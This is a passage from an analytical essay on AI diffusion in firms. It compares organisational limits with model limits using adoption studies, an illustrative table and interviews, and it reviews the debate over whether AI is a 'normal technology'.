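If firms built around AI start with 1% of a market and their sales double every year relative to those of established firms, they reach half the market after 6.6 years. If their relative sales grow by 50% a year instead, they take 11.3 years. Displacement at either rate would be faster than factory electrification but still gradual.

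It is also most plausible where newcomers need little equipment or permission, as in software and marketing, and less so for hospitals, since a new one needs the same licences as an old one. Even in software, entering a market doesn't guarantee customers. The number of new phone apps roughly doubled after coding agents spread, but their total use didn't rise.

Large established companies are also adopting AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that in 2025, 21% of these companies had AI deeply integrated into their processes or used it to produce goods and deliver services, up from 5% in 2022. Technology companies were far ahead of the others. Among them, those with more employees and a higher market value relative to their assets tended to be more advanced. Size doesn't seem to have held large companies back, though the sample doesn't include startups for comparison.

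### Separating the limits of firms from the limits of models

Low use of AI is consistent with both Patel's explanation and Narayanan and Kapoor's, so we can't use it to choose between them. Comparing results across firms and tasks is more informative. If two firms get different results from the same model on the same task, the cause is probably the firms. If one firm gets good results on some tasks and poor results on others, the cause is more likely to be the model. The invented figures below show the share of working time that AI saves.

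| | Well-documented task | Messy task |
|---|---|---|
| Well-organised firm | 40% | 8% |
| Poorly organised firm | 10% | 2% |

Better organisation multiplies the saving by four on either task. A model that handled the messy task as well as the well-documented one would multiply the messy task's saving by five. Together, these improvements would raise the lowest saving from 2% to 40%. Model capability and organisation both limit the saving, and because their effects multiply, improving one makes improving the other more valuable.

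The example also shows a gap in Costa's argument that absorptive capacity must explain why firms get different results. Absorptive capacity could explain why one firm saves 8% on the messy task and the other 2%, but not why neither saves 40%.

Organisations differ widely in how they adopt and use the same AI system. Chatterji and colleagues found that customers of ChatGPT's workplace product adopted it at different times, and that use varied by industry, job and seniority. Some of this variation comes from differences in the work itself, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how a company is organised.

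*Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026) gets a little closer by studying units within a single organisation where AI was widely available. It surveyed 260 people, and its interviews suggest that informal opinion leaders often influenced adoption more than official guidance did. Teams also lacked shared ways of working with AI, so each person had to experiment alone. These limits are organisational, which fits the link between management and AI adoption in the British survey. A much better model might still persuade some of the sceptics.

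*Position* (2026), a position paper on business uses of language models, concludes from similar research that the main obstacles are organisational integration, governance and fit with existing work, rather than model capability alone. But respondents can easily describe a model's weakness as an integration problem. For example, if staff have to build special software because a model can't operate the old system, a more capable model would remove that obstacle.

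For tasks within one firm, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Patel's business is a useful case because he has no procurement department and has spent years trying to build AI tools for it. He said in the interview that he still hires people for tasks that involve only reading and writing text. He rated the models at about seven out of ten for picking the best clips from a transcript, and said he couldn't coach them to improve as he would an employee. Asplund's *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex* reports an interview with a manager at an AI data company who found that reliability fell sharply once a task connected more than four or five systems.

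Differences in AI adoption between tasks can have causes besides capability. Doctors use AI much more for visit notes than for diagnosis, but diagnosis also carries more liability. A more accurate model would probably narrow that gap without closing it.

AI developers offer a better test, because they have expert staff and a strong incentive to use their own products well. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up progress by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. If even these firms gained so little, an important limit must have been the models themselves or the work that models couldn't yet speed up. The gain also at least tripled in six months, which is very fast for organisational change alone. However, these are rough estimates from one executive, whose company sells the models.

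A clearer test would change either the model or the firm, but not both. If a firm kept the same model for two years and its gains kept growing, the growth would have to come from learning and reorganisation. If gains jumped within weeks of a new model's release at firms that had changed nothing else, the old model would have been the limit. Frequent model updates make the first test hard to run. At the company that doubled its pull requests, most of the increase came as developers gained experience with AI, but the tools were also improving over the same months.

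### Critics of the normal-technology view

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". It compares AI to smartphones and social media, which spread within years, rather than to the personal computer. It also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI products still need large amounts of hand-written code, and points out that AI now writes about 90% of Claude Code.

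This is good evidence that firms can build applications faster than the original essay suggested, but not that customers change their work any faster. The critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion" and objects mainly to the conclusion that AI is therefore a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor had answered earlier critics in their newsletter, after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They wrote that disappointment with one model shouldn't persuade anyone of their view, and that a breakthrough shouldn't count against it, because their argument doesn't depend on capability stalling. They also distinguished deployment from diffusion. Nearly a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. (OpenAI had given that figure for free users; among paying subscribers it was 7%.)

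GPT-5 partly undermines this example. It selected automatically when to reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this dramatically increased the use of reasoning. The product change removed the barrier without requiring users to learn anything. Their example of air traffic control is more persuasive. Institutions there still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better equipment has existed for decades and the consequences of not modernising are enormous.

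At first they dismissed the impression that AI is spreading so fast as a cognitive bias. They now accept that it has a real cause, since new capabilities reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

They also restated their main claim more modestly, saying essentially that a long causal chain separates AI capability from its effects on society, and that many of the limits lie outside the AI systems. They call this "a very weak claim", and Amodei could accept most of it. The forecast of decades also depends on those outside limits easing slowly, which has to be tested industry by industry.

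Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly make better versions of themselves. They plan to develop their agent leaderboard, HAL, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They think this capability is necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient. If firms in a field still make little use of agents several years after the agents reach that level, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, whereas if use rises sharply within a year or two, that would support Amodei's forecast and Patel's view that the models had been the main limit.
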